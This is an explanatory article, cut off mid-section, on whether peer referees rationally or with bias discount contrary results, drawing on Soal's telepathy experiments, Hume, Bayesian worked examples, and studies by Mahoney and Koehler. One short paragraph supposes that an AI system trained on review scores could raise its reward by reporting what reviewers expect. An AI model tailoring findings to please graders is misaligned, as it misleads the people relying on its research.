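# Is it rational or biased for a referee to discount results that contradict what the referee believes?

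## What a referee judges, and where belief can enter

In peer review, a scientific journal or conference asks specialists, called referees, to assess a manuscript and advise on publication. Referees already have beliefs about the subject, and those beliefs affect their assessments. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) found that scientists rate a study's quality higher when its result agrees with what they already think. Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers of science disagree about whether this is a fault in the referee or sound reasoning from what the referee knows.

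Research on telepathy supplies a hard case. *From the archive* (Scott, 1988) tells the story of S. G. Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, whose experiments the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad described admiringly in an account published in 1944. Soal had a man named Basil Shackleton guess a series of cards as another person looked at each one. Over 40 sessions Shackleton scored far above chance on the card that would come next, though not on the card then in view. The precautions were unusually strict. Many witnesses attended, and in some of the experiments the target was not chosen until the moment of the guess, when someone drew a counter from a bag without looking. After each session the experimenters copied the score sheets by hand and posted the copies to Broad in front of witnesses.

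Suppose a referee who thinks telepathy almost certainly does not exist reviews Soal's report and must rate the quality of its method. The referee can find no gap in the precautions but does not believe the result. Should that disbelief lower the rating for the method?

### Three questions in one score

Whether it is rational for a referee to discount results that contradict the referee's beliefs depends on what the referee's score is for. A referee judges whether the study is sound, whether its claim is true, and whether the journal should publish it, often with only one score to cover all three.

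A study is sound if the researchers designed and carried it out so that its result depends on the truth. If Shackleton had no special ability, a sound experiment would very probably have shown him scoring at chance. Soundness does not guarantee a true conclusion, because luck sometimes produces a misleading result. A careless study can also happen to reach a true conclusion. The decision to publish depends on other things too, such as the study's novelty and its usefulness to other researchers. An editor may have good reason to publish a sound study whose claim the referee thinks is false, because publication lets other people check it.

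The reviews of a recent telepathy paper suggest how much a single verdict can hide. The paper concerns the ganzfeld experiment, which *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* describes. A "receiver" sits in uniform red light with white noise in the ears while a distant "sender" concentrates on a picture or film clip, and the receiver then tries to pick that target out of four. Guessing alone gives 25% hits. Tressoldi and Storm (2024), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, pooled 78 publications from 1974 to 2020 and reported a small effect above chance. They had submitted their analysis plan for review before carrying it out. The plan, *Stage 1 Registered Report* (2021), received one verdict of "approved" and two of "approved with reservations". The finished analysis, in the 2023 version of *Stage 2 Registered Report*, received two of "approved with reservations" and one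 of "not approved".

We can't conclude that an unwelcome result caused the drop, because different referees judged the two stages, and the plan concerned experiments whose results were largely in print already. The label "not approved" is also ambiguous. A referee might choose it because the statistics are flawed, because they are convinced that telepathy is impossible, or because they think such a paper harms the literature, and an editor could tell which only from the referee's written report. Belief can also affect several of a referee's answers at once. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman report that readers whose expectations a study had confirmed rated its method higher and its findings more important.

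### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Probability theory has a definite account of how belief should bear on the question of truth. It uses three quantities. The *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the study in question. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it measures how strong the evidence is. The *posterior* is the probability the person gives the claim after taking the study into account. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true set against the probability that it is false:

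posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose a referee gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A study then reports a result that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The posterior odds are 4 to 9, so the referee should now give the claim a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

A referee can consistently think that a study is good and still doubt its conclusion. Suppose the referee finds a hundred claims equally doubtful, and ten of them are true. If each claim is studied once, and the result is positive for 40% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, four positive results will be right and nine will be wrong. A positive result should therefore raise the referee's confidence in a claim from 10% to about 31%, which leaves the claim more likely false than true.

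With telepathy the prior is far lower. The textbook chapter *Bayesian statistics* describes a reader who is 99.9% certain that telepathy does not exist, and 98% certain after seeing a study. That shift takes a likelihood ratio of about 20, which is substantial evidence by the usual conventions. Tressoldi and Storm report that when Rouder and colleagues reanalysed an earlier set of ganzfeld studies in 2013, they obtained a Bayes factor of 330 in favour of an effect. (A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio that averages over the different sizes an effect might have.) Taken at face value, 330 would raise the same reader's belief in telepathy from 0.1% to about 25%.

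Rouder and colleagues questioned how experimenters had randomised the targets, and pointed out that effects were smaller in studies randomised by computer than in those randomised by hand. The proponents replied that this comparison mixed different categories of study. Both sides were arguing about whether the studies were sound, and the likelihood ratio depends on that. If a study would have produced the same result whether or not the claim was true, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the posterior in the example of the 10% referee would stay at 10%.

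No one disputes that the prior belongs in the judgement of truth, where the formula requires it. It can also play some part in the decision to publish, since an editor may reasonably ask for more evidence before printing a very improbable claim. The dispute is over whether it should affect the judgement of soundness. Rouder and colleagues based their doubt on the studies' method of randomisation, which anyone could check. A referee who marks down Soal's method because of what Soal found is relying only on the result, and is letting the prior affect the estimate of the result's value as evidence.

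### Contrary results and null results

Discussions of this subject easily confuse null results with contrary results. A *null result* is a failure to find an effect in the data. A *contrary result* is one that contradicts what the referee believes, so the same result can be contrary for one referee and not for another.

Soal's own career contains both kinds of result. In the mid-1930s he collected over 120,000 card guesses and found nothing above chance. This null result agreed with his beliefs and, by Scott's account, suited him well enough, since he was a sceptic and openly scornful of J. B. Rhine's card-guessing work in America. At a colleague's urging, he then rescored the guesses against the cards just before and just after the target, and two people stood out, including Shackleton. This strong effect contradicted the beliefs Soal then professed, as well as those of every sceptic who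 read about it.

For believers in telepathy, by contrast, the unwelcome result is a null one. In 1999 Milton and Wiseman pooled 30 ganzfeld studies and found an average effect close to zero. Tressoldi and Storm, who argue for the effect, report that figure and immediately add that another statistician, using a different test on the same trials, found a hit rate of 27%, which was statistically significantly above chance. The addition may be fair, but welcome results seldom get this kind of second look.

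A referee can dislike null results for reasons that have nothing to do with belief. A study may find no effect because it was too small to detect one, and a referee who objects on that ground will do so whether or not they believe the effect exists. Evidence that referees or journals prefer positive findings is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they discount results they disbelieve.

### Bacon and Hume

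People have complained about discounting contrary evidence since at least 1620, when Francis Bacon wrote in the *Novum Organum* that the human mind, once it has adopted an opinion, draws everything else into agreement with it. People overlook contrary instances, despise them, or find some distinction to set them aside, even when those instances are stronger and more numerous. The James Lind Library's *Bacon F (1645)* gives the passage in translation, with Bacon's illustration. Someone showed a doubter the pictures hung in a temple by people who had prayed and survived shipwreck, and asked whether he still denied the power of the gods. The doubter asked where the pictures were of those who had prayed and drowned. Bacon thought the habit did its subtlest damage in philosophy and the sciences. He added that negative instances, which people are quick to dismiss, have more force than positive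 ones in establishing a general truth.

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, counts discounting evidence against one's position as a form of confirmation bias. But his definition covers only the "inappropriate" bolstering of beliefs, so it cannot show that a referee who discounts contrary results is biased without first showing that the discounting is inappropriate.

The defence of discounting goes back to David Hume's mid-eighteenth-century essay on miracles. Hume argues in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence, which includes his past experience as well as the report in front of him. We trust witnesses because we have generally found their reports to be true. When a witness reports something that has never been known to happen, our experience that witnesses are reliable conflicts with our experience of how the world works,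 and each weakens the other. Hume concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that this had happened or that the speaker was deceiving him or had been deceived.

Hume also gave the awkward example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", since nothing in his experience resembled it. Hume saw no difficulty in the prince being wrong, because he was describing how to weigh evidence, which doesn't guarantee a correct answer. But the example leaves open what it would take for such a person to find out that he was wrong.

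In 1955 the two traditions met over Soal's experiments. George Price, a medical researcher at the University of Minnesota who had believed in telepathy until he read Hume, attacked the whole field in the journal *Science*. Time's *science challenge to psi* reprints a passage in which he wrote that results must come from deliberate fraud or mildly abnormal mental conditions if clerical error, faulty statistics or stray sensory clues could not explain them. Price had no evidence that Soal had cheated, but inferred how likely fraud was from how improbable the result was.

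Meehl and Scriven (1956), in *Compatibility of Science and ESP*, answered that by the same reasoning people should have accused Michelson and Morley of fraud, because their null result, a failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, contradicted the physics of their day. They said the argument works only if telepathy is incompatible with modern science and modern science is complete and correct. They also objected that an accusation of fraud can be made against any experiment, however many people watched it. But the physicist P. W. Bridgman, whose comment appeared directly after theirs, thought Hume's position irrefutable.

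In *Apology to Rhine and Soal*, Price (1972) wrote that he had been highly unfair to Rhine and suspected that he had been unfair to Soal too. Six years later Betty Markwick showed that Soal's lists of targets contained inserted digits, nearly all of which counted as hits, and most parapsychologists conceded that he had manipulated the data. Scott, writing in a sceptics' magazine, takes the affair as proof that believers accept defective evidence too readily. The narrower lesson for refereeing is that a referee sees a report and not the study itself. Soal's report stated that the original records were in an archive, when he had lost them, and no reading of his precautions on paper would have exposed the fraud. Price's doubt was correct, while a referee who judged only the described method would have given it a high mark. But one correct doubt does not show how often such doubts are correct,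 and an experimenter like Michelson or Morley would have met the same suspicion.

### Where the two positions part

One position is that probability theory requires referees to discount results that contradict a belief they have good grounds for, because such a result is some evidence that something went wrong in the study. On this view, a referee who rates the method as if the result were unknown ignores relevant information.

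The opposing position is that discounting contradictory results makes errors harder to correct, because the results that could best expose a mistaken belief are the ones that people who hold it discount. A referee should judge whether a study is sound by its method, and use prior belief only to judge whether its result is true.

They disagree over how to tell a justified discount from a biased one, since Price's reasoning and plain prejudice would have led to the same low score. They also disagree about how accurate referees' priors are, which determines whether the typical doubter is more like Price doubting Soal or the prince doubting frost. A discount may be reasonable for one referee, but if many referees share the same belief and all apply it, the studies that could have changed their minds may never be published.

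The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers can train an AI system to do research using review scores as a *reward signal*, the score that training pushes the system to increase. If reviewers give lower scores to results that contradict their beliefs, the system could raise its score by reporting what they expect.

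## Experiments in which scientists rated studies that agreed or disagreed with them

To test directly whether a study's result affects referees' opinions of its method, an experimenter can give different referees the same method with different results. *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) reported the first well-known experiment of this kind. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) calls it the earliest rigorous demonstration that people process evidence in a biased way. The referees thought they were reviewing a real manuscript, and only four of the 57 who later answered a questionnaire said they had been at all suspicious.

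### One manuscript in five versions

Mahoney, a psychologist, needed a question on which he could guess his referees' beliefs. Behaviour modification, then a popular approach, changes what people do by rewarding desired behaviour. Some psychologists had begun to argue that rewards undermine a person's own interest in an activity, so that a child who wins prizes for schoolwork may care less about it once the prizes stop. Almost all behaviourists denied this and said that rewards often increase interest. Mahoney picked 75 people from the 1974 list of guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which strongly promoted behaviourist methods, and assumed that they shared its outlook.

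The manuscript was a short report of an invented experiment on preschool children. After two weeks of observation, one group spent four weeks earning toy prizes for getting better at puzzles. A second group had the same puzzles and books but no prizes, and a third had no access to them. Six weeks after that, all three groups could use the puzzles and books every day for four weeks, without prizes. This last stage was the test, since the dispute was about what happens to children's interest after rewards end. An associate editor of the journal confirmed that the introduction and method met its standards.

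Mahoney randomly assigned each referee one of five versions of a manuscript, all with the same introduction, method and bibliography. In the first, the results supported the use of rewards. For the second, he swapped the labels and corresponding data for two of the three curves in the graph, so that with the same numbers, reward appeared to undermine interest. The contrary result was therefore as clear as the agreeing one, and it was not a null result. The third version had no results. Mahoney told its referees that the missing parts were still in preparation and that the editor would assess them separately. The last two versions contained ambiguous data, followed by a discussion arguing either that reward had done no harm or that it had.

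Mahoney received 67 reviews. The referees rated several aspects of the paper as poor, marginal, adequate or good, which he scored as 0, 2, 4 and 6. He scored their recommendations on the same scale, from 0 for "reject" through major and minor revisions to 6 for "accept". The last column of the table concerns a mistake he accidentally left in the manuscript.

| Version | Reviews | Method | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Noticed the mistake |
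|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing results | 12 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contrary results | 14 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71.4% |
| No results shown | 14 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 35.7% |
| Mixed results, discussion favours reward | 13 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 53.8% |
| Mixed results, discussion opposes reward | 14 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 28.6% |

On average, referees rated the method slightly better than adequate when the results agreed with behaviourism and slightly better than marginal when they did not. The typical recommendation was between major and minor revisions for results that agreed, and a little below major revisions for results that did not. Ratings of the topic's relevance hardly differed, at 5.2 and 4.9, so the referees who saw contrary results did not mark everything down.

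The referees' opinions of the method were nevertheless hard to separate from their opinions of the whole paper. Among referees who saw clear results, the correlation between the method rating and the recommendation was 0.94, where 1 would mean that either score could be predicted exactly from the other. A journal would therefore have learned little more from both scores than from one. Mahoney suggested a halo effect, in which a general liking or dislike for a paper spreads to the ratings of its parts.

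The written comments were just as divided. A referee who saw results that agreed with behaviourism called the paper "a very fine study", while one who saw contrary results found "so many problems with this paper, it is difficult to decide where to begin". Another in the contrary group feared that unwary readers would draw a mistaken conclusion, which is an objection to publishing the paper, not to its methods. But one behaviourist who saw no results wrote that the paper would merit publication only if the rewarded children's performance got worse, which was the contrary result.

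### How much weight the scores can bear

Mahoney's groups had only 12 to 14 referees each, and method ratings varied widely within the two groups that had clear results, with standard deviations of about two points on a six-point scale. The difference of 1.8 points between those groups was barely statistically significant. Mahoney's confidence interval for the difference, 0.34 to 3.78, seems to contain an error, because it is centred on 2.06, the value of his test statistic. An interval of the same width centred on 1.8 runs from about 0.1 to 3.5. The effect of a contrary result on the method rating could therefore have been anywhere from trivial to more than half the scale.

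The experiment also did not establish whether contrary results made referees harsher about the method or agreeing results made them more lenient. Either would mean they were not judging the method alone, but only the first is discounting. Referees who saw no results gave the method 3.4, about halfway between the other two groups, and the difference between them and the contrary group was not significant. The recommendations give more support to harshness. Referees who saw contrary results were significantly less favourable than those who saw none, while those who saw agreeing results were about as favourable as those who saw none. But several referees with the incomplete manuscript said they were assuming that the rest would be satisfactory, so they may have judged it more favourably than they would have judged a finished paper.

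The data in the ambiguous versions did not clearly contradict behaviourism, yet referees rated the method about as low as in the contrary version and recommended rejection more strongly. Which side the discussion took made no significant difference. Referees can evidently give a disappointing paper's method a lower rating even when the paper contradicts no one, so some of the low ratings for the contrary version may have had causes other than disagreement.

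Mahoney also never asked the referees what they thought about rewards. If some of them didn't share the journal's view, or had no view, his comparison probably understates how much belief affected the ratings of those who did share it. The experiment also cannot show whether the referees with the firmest beliefs gave the most lopsided ratings.

Mahoney also found that the referees agreed little with one another. He measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. The value for method was 0.03, although the referees had predicted 0.69. Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, considered such low values probably genuine. In ordinary journal records, agreement might be low because manuscripts differ in difficulty or because some reviewers know who the author is, but Mahoney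 had controlled for both.

But the 0.03 is weaker evidence of disagreement than it appears. An intraclass correlation compares the differences between the things rated with the differences among people rating the same thing. Treating the five versions as the things rated reproduces Mahoney's values from his other statistics. Since all five had the same method, referees who ignored the results would also have produced a value near zero. The wide spread of scores within each group is better evidence that the referees disagreed about the method.

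The same calculation explains why agreement on the recommendation was higher, at 0.30. The versions differed in their results, and the referees reacted to those differences in similar ways. Cicchetti points out that when referees share a bias, they agree more but their judgements are less valid. So an editor who receives two matching reviews of an unwelcome result can't assume that the agreement confirms either review.

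### The mistake that nobody planned

The method section of Mahoney's manuscript said that eight children were randomly divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Referees who saw results could also spot the mistake from the table, which gave data for 12 children, the number he had intended. Mahoney noticed the mistake only later, and then counted how many referees in each group had mentioned it. Three of the 12 referees who saw results that agreed with their views mentioned it, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw contrary results.

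Whether referees noticed the inconsistent numbers in the manuscript is a different kind of evidence from their ratings. An invented study has no correct quality score, but the inconsistency was real and every referee could have noticed it. Referees who had reason to dislike the result were more accurate on this point, and both sides of the dispute can use that finding in their arguments.

But the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more referee had noticed the mistake in the agreeing version. The results for the ambiguous versions also don't fit the idea that contradiction simply makes people read more carefully. Seven of 13 referees noticed the mistake when the discussion defended rewards, and only four of 14 when it attacked them. The groups were so small that chance may explain both this reversal and part of the larger difference.

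### Beliefs that the experimenter supplied or recorded

Later researchers addressed the gap in Mahoney's design by finding out what their participants believed. Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's result before reading the report, which let the researchers classify the result as agreeing or disagreeing with each reader's own expectation. They also gave some readers an explanation of the finding. This changed how obvious and interesting readers thought the finding was, but not how they rated the method.

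In the first of his two studies, Koehler invented two scientific issues so that no one could already have an opinion on them. He then led advanced graduate students in the sciences to hold a weak or a strong belief about them. The students rated studies of high or low quality whose results agreed or disagreed with that belief. They rated the studies that agreed with them higher, which Koehler called the *agreement effect*. The effect was larger among students with strong beliefs.

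Koehler gave students beliefs about an imaginary issue, which rules out several other explanations for the agreement effect. Mahoney's referees shared training and a professional interest in behaviour modification as well as a belief about it, and any of these might have affected their ratings. Koehler's students had no career or reputation that depended on the issue, so the effect evidently occurs even when people have nothing to protect, although having something to protect may well enlarge it. Koehler's result for strong beliefs also fits later work by other researchers. MacCoun reports that the effect is robust among people with extreme attitudes, but that experimenters have had difficulty reproducing it among people with moderate ones.

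In his second study, Koehler studied a dispute in which the beliefs were real and long-standing. He took names from parapsychological and sceptical organisations and posted each person a report of an invented ganzfeld experiment on telepathy. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom 38% (roughly 74) replied, and 131 sceptics, of whom 30% (roughly 39) replied.

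The report described either a careful or a careless experiment, with either a positive or a negative result. The careful and careless versions differed in, for example, how the experimenters randomised the targets, how they separated sender and receiver, and whether the judges were blind to the target. Some parapsychologists received a version with no result. Everyone answered nine questions on a seven-point scale and could add comments.

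Both groups gave higher ratings to the experiment whose result agreed with them. According to the post, the effect was larger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.10, against the usual threshold of 0.05). MacCoun describes the effect as stronger among "hard-nosed" sceptics without mentioning this. With only about ten sceptics for each version of the report, the evidence that they were more affected than the parapsychologists is weak. If they were, Koehler's first study suggests that the reason may be that they held their belief more strongly.

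The comments did not follow the ratings closely. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* reports that most comments were negative whatever the quality of the experiment, and that the careful version did not attract significantly fewer complaints overall. Sceptics criticised the careful version less than the careless one, while parapsychologists criticised both equally. So although sceptics' ratings depended more on the result than parapsychologists' ratings did, their comments seem to have depended more on the method. The blog's author guesses that some sceptics gave a low mark and then could not justify it in detail. An editor reading those reviews would have learned more from the comments than from the scores.

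In both studies the agreement effect was larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the method or the clarity of the results, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. A referee can look in the report for evidence that the experimenter used a proper random sequence, but overall quality has no such fixed answer, so belief has more room to influence the mark. But a general mark may reasonably reflect a suspicion that something went wrong that the report doesn't describe, while a mark for randomisation should concern only the randomisation. Koehler judged from a Bayesian analysis that the pattern might be defensible.

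### Belief or a liking for positive findings

Some referees may prefer studies that found an effect, whatever they believed beforehand. An experiment can separate this preference from a preference for studies that agree with the referee's beliefs if its participants expect no effect. Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) did this in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* by asking psychologists about astrology.

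Hergovich and his colleagues had 711 participants complete an online questionnaire about their beliefs, including belief in astrology, and rate a short abstract. Every version of the abstract described an attempt to predict 40 kinds of behaviour, such as drinking alcohol or being willing to share money. The predictors were either the Big Five, the broad personality traits many psychologists use to describe people, or astrological factors such as a person's sun sign. The versions also differed in the quality of the study and in whether the predictions succeeded. The best astrological study had 187 participants and three astrologers who rated every horoscope independently, while the worst had 27 participants and one astrologer.

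When astrology succeeded, the main astrological factors predicted 15 of the 40 behaviours. When it failed, they predicted two, the number expected by chance at a 5% significance threshold. The psychologists rated the quality of the research higher when astrology failed. The failure was in effect a null result, so a general liking for positive findings cannot explain their ratings.

The materials also show how hard it is to change only a study's result. In the low-quality version where astrology succeeded, the abstract listed a correlation of 0.23 among 27 people as statistically significant, but with so few people it would have to be about 0.38. The matching version where astrology failed had fewer mistakes of this kind because it listed fewer correlations. A reader who checked the figures would therefore have had a legitimate reason to rate the successful study lower. Probably few readers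 checked, and the problem does not affect the high-quality versions in the same way, since much smaller correlations are significant among 187 people.

Hergovich and his colleagues called the preference a confirmation bias, but many people would think a psychologist who is told that horoscopes predicted 15 of 40 behaviours should suspect a mistake.

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024), in *The Null Result Penalty*, studied the opposite case, where a null result is the surprising one. They gave economists short descriptions of studies, some of which included a forecast of the result by experts in the field. The economists rated studies with null results lower than studies with large, statistically significant ones, and this penalty was larger when the experts had predicted a large effect. An aversion to null results cannot by itself explain that difference, because the results were null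 whatever the experts had predicted.

In this experiment, unlike the others, the economists learned what other experts expected, which may not have matched their own beliefs. They also estimated the chance that a journal would publish the study, and someone could give a low estimate because they expect referees to be hostile, without sharing that hostility. The larger penalty appeared in those estimates, but an expert forecast of a large effect did not clearly lower the economists' ratings of a null study's quality. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how researchers expect journals to treat contrary null results than of how they judge the quality of such studies themselves.

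### Changing the claim instead of the result

In *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*, Butzer (2020) gave 100 people with a background in psychology one of two almost identical abstracts, with 50 people per version. Both versions reported the same findings, but one presented them as parapsychology and the other as neuroscience. Those who read the neuroscience version rated the findings as stronger and the study as more valid and more reliable.

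Among those who read the parapsychology version, people more sympathetic to such ideas gave higher ratings. Butzer measured this sympathy with a scale of "transcendentalism", which covers beliefs and experiences related to parapsychology, consciousness and the nature of reality. This result is only a correlation, because researchers can't randomly assign long-held beliefs. People who score high on the scale might differ in other ways, such as being more generous raters in general.

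The difference between the two groups does not have this weakness, because Butzer assigned the abstracts at random. But it could reflect the different priors of claims about telepathy and brain activity, which properly affect a judgement of whether the conclusion is correct. A lower rating for the reliability of the measurements is much harder to defend, unless the reader thinks that parapsychologists make more errors than neuroscientists. The participants may have thought so, and we could not tell from a single rating whether they had reasoned this way or simply disliked the topic.

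Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found no sign that scientific training weakens the influence of belief. They asked undergraduates and psychological scientists to evaluate invented findings that varied in design and strength. Beliefs about the hypotheses influenced both groups' evaluations, especially the scientists'. But the scientists were better judges in one respect, because only graduate students and faculty could recognise weak results from an experiment.

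These findings come from a conference poster and deserve less weight than those of a full published study. They also fit both views of discounting. Experts may be more attached to their theories than undergraduates are, or they may rely on their beliefs more because they have better grounds for them.

### What would make the use of a result a mistake

MacCoun distinguishes several ways to show that a judgement is biased. One is to compare people who have judged the same thing, as Koehler did with sceptics and parapsychologists. If they disagree, someone may be biased, but we can't tell who from the disagreement alone, and both may be wrong. MacCoun adds that a Bayesian might not even count the disagreement as evidence of bias, because two people who start from different priors can reason correctly and still reach different conclusions.

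Another way is to compare the judgement with the truth. In these experiments that is possible only for flaws visible on the page, such as the impossible number of children in Mahoney's manuscript or the careless randomisation in Koehler's. If a referee suspected that an assistant had recorded the preschool children's scores wrongly, there would be no fact to check the suspicion against, because no one carried out the studies that the participants rated.

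When judging a study, a person may neglect information that matters or rely on information that should not matter. An experimenter can detect either by changing one item at a time. If the method stays the same and the ratings change with the result, the participants must have relied on the result. To call this a mistake, the experimenter also needs a standard by which the result is irrelevant.

Almost everyone agrees on how much some kinds of information should count. Cicchetti describes a second experiment by Mahoney and colleagues, in which 68 volunteer referees received manuscripts that were identical except that some cited forthcoming papers by their invented authors. Referees rated the manuscripts with these citations as more innovative and more publishable. Few people would defend that difference, because a reference to an author's unpublished work adds very little to the case for a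 paper.

Mahoney judged referees by a standard he took from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a failed prediction can refute a theory but a successful one can never prove it. On that view, contrary results are more informative, and referees who prefer results that agree with them have the logic of science backwards. But a failed prediction counts against a theory only if the study was sound, and a referee can't use Popper's argument to judge how likely that is. Koehler found the same kind of preference, but he measured it against probability theory and concluded that it might be reasonable. He and Mahoney disagreed far more about the standard than about the data. Which standard applies to a referee's rating of a method depends on whether a study's result can reveal anything about how researchers conducted it that their description of the method does not.

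## The case that discounting contrary results is rational

An adult who steps on a bathroom scale and reads 20 kilograms concludes that the scale is faulty, even without inspecting it. They know roughly what they weigh, and a faulty scale is much more likely than a working one to show that number. Defenders of discounting think a referee should reason about studies in the same way, because a result is evidence about the reliability of the study as well as about the world.

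The NESS's *In Defense of Prior Probability* (2015), a post on a sceptics' website, uses the example of a damaged car. If your spouse shows you a dent with some blood and brown hair and says they hit a deer, you will probably believe them, but if they say they hit a bigfoot, you will want more evidence. Both sides of the dispute about refereeing accept this reasoning, because it concerns whether the claim is true. Defenders of discounting go further and argue that a surprising result should also lower the referee's opinion of the method.

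### A worked example

Suppose a referee gives a belief a probability of 0.9 and, before seeing a study's result, gives the study a 0.7 chance of being sound. Suppose also that a sound study contradicts the belief 5% of the time if the belief is true and 80% of the time if it is false. An unsound study contradicts it half the time, whether or not the belief is true.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 such cases, 7,000 of the studies are sound. The belief is true in 6,300 of those cases, and 315 of the studies contradict it by chance. The belief is false in the other 700, and 560 of the studies correctly contradict it. The 3,000 unsound studies add 1,500 contrary results. The referee therefore sees 2,375 contrary results, of which only 875, or 37%, come from sound studies. The belief is still true in 1,665 of the 2,375 cases, or 70%.

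So a referee who receives a contrary result should lower their estimate of the study's soundness from 0.70 to 0.37, and their confidence in the belief from 0.90 to 0.70. After an agreeing result, the two figures would be 0.80 and 0.96. A second referee, who gives the belief a probability of only 0.1 but shares all the other estimates, would find the contrary result unsurprising and rate the study's soundness at 0.77.

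| Prior for the belief | Study's result | Soundness afterwards | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Contradicts the belief | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | Supports the belief | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | Contradicts the belief | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | Supports the belief | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The two referees read the same method and began with the same opinion of it. Each followed probability theory, and each rated the study higher when its result agreed with them. The agreement effect therefore appears without bias. The contradiction makes both referees less confident in the belief, and their opinions diverge only about the study.

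The first referee keeps the belief because the study might be unsound. If the referee had been certain that it was sound, the likelihood ratio would have been 16 to 1 against the belief (80% against 5%), and the referee's confidence in the belief would have fallen to 0.36. With a 30% chance that the study is unsound, the ratio is only about 3.8 to 1. That calculation uses the original 0.7 probability that the study is sound. Replacing it with the lowered figure of 0.37 would be double counting, because the referee's prior belief was already used to lower that figure.

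### When a result should change the mark for method

The same reasoning works for any numbers:

posterior odds of soundness = (chance of the result from a sound study ÷ chance of it from an unsound study) × prior odds of soundness

For the first referee, a sound study had a 12.5% chance of contradicting the belief (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80), and an unsound study had a 50% chance. A sound study was therefore a quarter as likely as an unsound one to produce the contrary result, so the odds that the study was sound fell from 7:3 to 7:12.

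Koehler suggested that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when they agree with its result, and become sceptical when they don't. He thought his scientists' ratings might be defensible on Bayesian grounds. The formula shows when that habit is reasonable.

One condition is that the referee must have a definite opinion. At a prior of 0.4, sound and unsound studies in the example would each contradict the belief half the time, so the result should not change the mark. At a prior of 0.99, the probability that the study is sound should fall to 0.21 after a contrary result and rise to 0.81 after an agreeing one. If referees are rational, the agreement effect should therefore be larger for those with strong beliefs, as it was among Koehler's graduate students.

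For discounting to be rational, the referee must also be unsure whether the study is sound. A referee who was 99% sure of the study's soundness beforehand should drop only to 96% after seeing the contrary result. This may be why the scientists' beliefs affected their general ratings more than their answers to specific questions, on which the report left less room for doubt.

The most doubtful condition is about how unsound studies go wrong. In the example, they contradict the belief half the time. But suppose most researchers share the belief and careless ones stop checking once they get the answer they expected, so that unsound studies contradict the belief only 10% of the time. Sound studies are then slightly more likely than unsound ones to produce a contrary result. The referee should *raise* the probability that the study is sound from 0.70 to 0.74 and lower the probability that the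 belief is true to 0.50. To justify marking down a contrary study, a referee therefore needs some reason to think that mistakes would produce that result. Mahoney's behaviourists would have had to think it fairly likely that a botched experiment would show rewards doing harm.

No one can tell from the existing experiments whether scientists discount contrary results by the right amount. The scientists gave marks on scales of a few points, which do not convert into probabilities, and the experimenters didn't ask them how often they thought sound and unsound studies give misleading results. The formula explains why an agreement effect does not prove bias, but a biased referee would show the same effect.

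### Whether evidence can still change the referee's mind

A correspondent quoted by The NESS worried that people could use this reasoning against any claim they disliked, either by demanding arbitrarily strong evidence or by lowering their prior, after seeing the evidence, just enough to dismiss it. The post's author replied that any rule for interpreting evidence trades false positives against false negatives, and that ignoring priors produces far too many false positives. He admitted that a prior is a judgement, but said it is an easy one at the extremes, as when a company claims to have a device that produces free energy. He hoped that individual biases would average out across the scientific community. That hope is reasonable when scientists' biases differ, but a bias that most of them share will not average out.

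The worked example gives a better answer to the correspondent. A referee who keeps the original prior will eventually change their mind if further studies of the same kind all contradict the belief and each has its own independent chance of being unsound.

| Contrary studies so far | Belief | Soundness of each study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
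| 4 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

After two contrary studies, the referee thinks the belief is probably false. After three, the referee trusts each study as much as before seeing its result, because the contrary result that made the first study look suspicious no longer seems surprising. A rational referee should therefore withdraw the discount as similar results accumulate.

This depends on the studies having independent faults. If all four used the same defective equipment, the later ones would add little to the first. It also depends on the referee seeing the later studies, which may never appear if journals reject the early ones and the researchers give up.

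Some evidence suggests that readers can err by discounting too little. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* describes students who were too ready to believe that far-fetched treatments had worked, partly because they didn't appreciate how much a treatment's plausibility matters. Explaining the implausibility to them reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

### Duhem's problem and the motion of the moon

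When a prediction fails, scientists often blame a supporting assumption rather than the theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theory rarely predicts anything by itself. A scientist also has to assume something about the instruments, the surroundings and the calculations, so a failed prediction does not show whether the theory or one of these assumptions is wrong. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem. For a referee judging a contrary result, one of the assumptions in question is that the study was sound.

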